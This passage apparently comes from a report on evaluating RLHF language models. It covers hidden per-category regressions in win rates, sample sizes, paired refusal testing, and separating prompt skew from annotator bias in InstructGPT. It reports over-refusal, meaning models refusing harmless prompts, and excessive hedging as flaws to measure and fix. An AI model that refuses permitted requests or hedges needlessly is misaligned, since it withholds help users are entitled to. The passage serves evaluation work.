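The overall win rate is 60%, which looks like a clear improvement. But it consists of 60.8% on 95% of the prompts and 45% on the other 5%:

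$$0.95 \times 60.8\% + 0.05 \times 45\% \approx 60\%.$$

People who use the product mainly for spreadsheets got a worse model. An average can hide an even larger loss. If the new model lost every spreadsheet comparison and won 63.2% of the others, its overall win rate would still be 60%.

As in the quota example, a random test set contains too few prompts from rare categories. About 50 of 1,000 would concern spreadsheets, so the team could not distinguish 45% from an even 50%. It would need about 780 spreadsheet prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The team can collect that many for the few categories with high ratios and fewer for the rest, then weight each category's results by its share of traffic to get the overall rate.

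Testing many categories also produces false alarms. With 20 categories and no real differences, one would on average look significant at the 5% level. The team should retest any suspicious result on fresh prompts before paying for new data.

A low win rate on spreadsheet prompts can have causes other than skew. The reference model may be unusually good at spreadsheets, or the task may be hard for both models. The team can check by collecting new comparisons on spreadsheet prompts and measuring how often the reward model predicts the preferred response. If it is right 72% of the time elsewhere and 55% of the time on spreadsheets, the comparison data is the likely problem. If it is equally accurate on both, the cause is probably the policy's training or its basic abilities.

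For refusals, the team should count the pairs in which the model handles both prompts correctly, instead of reporting separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of their 100 harmless counterparts, it handles both correctly in between 70 and 80 pairs. The failures will often cluster in one or two subjects. Those subjects need more borderline prompts if the model refuses the harmless half, and more adversarial ones if it answers the harmful half.

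Jordan's tests also turned up several ways to measure refusals wrongly:

- Software that looks for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, when judges who read the answers put it at 20.9%. The model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5 the software made the opposite error, reporting 7.0% instead of 11.5%.
- One answer per prompt isn't always enough. When Jordan repeated the harmless and controversial prompts that a model had refused, up to 14% of them drew both refusals and answers.
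- Blocks by a separate classifier need their own count, since they call for a different fix.

Old public tests work poorly for this check because nearly every recent model passes XSTest. A team should write new pairs on subjects from its own traffic and keep them out of training.

The fifth check is based on the Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 cases. A team could take 200 requests that the model handles well in chat and run them again with a list of tools and a long system prompt. If the model's behavior changes, the pool probably lacks prompts in that format. This check finds only failures that depend on format, so the team has to build agent scenarios to cover dilemmas that arise only when an agent acts on its own.

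How often to repeat the checks depends on how fast usage changes. Comparing shares costs little because it needs no annotators. An annual check would come too late for a product like Codex, where long tasks became far more common within six months.

### Telling skew from annotators' preferences

A model's bad habit can also come from the annotators who judged the answers. To separate this cause from the prompts, a team should run two experiments, one that changes only the prompts and one that changes only the annotators or their instructions.

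InstructGPT sometimes accepted the false premise of a question. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because the training set had few such questions. The model also hedged too much, listing several possible answers to simple questions that had one clear answer. They partly blame this on their instructions, which told annotators to reward humility about what the model knows.

They didn't run the experiments that would confirm either suspicion, but it is easy to say what the results should look like. The numbers in this table are invented:

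| Comparison data used for training | Accepts false premises | Hedges on simple questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 30% |
| Same annotators and instructions, plus 500 false-premise prompts | 15% | 30% |
| Same prompts, instructions that penalize needless hedging | 40% | 12% |

If new prompts fix a flaw such as excessive hedging while the annotators stay the same, prompt skew was the cause. If only new annotator instructions fix it, adding prompts would have made it worse, because the same annotators would have rewarded hedging on those prompts too.

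One version of this check needs no retraining. The original annotators judge pairs of answers to a few hundred new prompts, and the team compares their choices with the reward model's scores. Suppose one answer corrects a false premise and the other accepts it. If the annotators choose the correction but the reward model scores the other answer higher, their judgment was fine, and the model had too little data to learn it. If the annotators choose the answer that accepts the premise, the team has to change its instructions or its annotators.

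Ouyang and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed the annotators. The new annotators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the tastes of about 40 contractors. However, the new group came from the same vendors, so it probably shared many of those tastes, and the result doesn't show whether the preference would hold on prompts that neither group saw.
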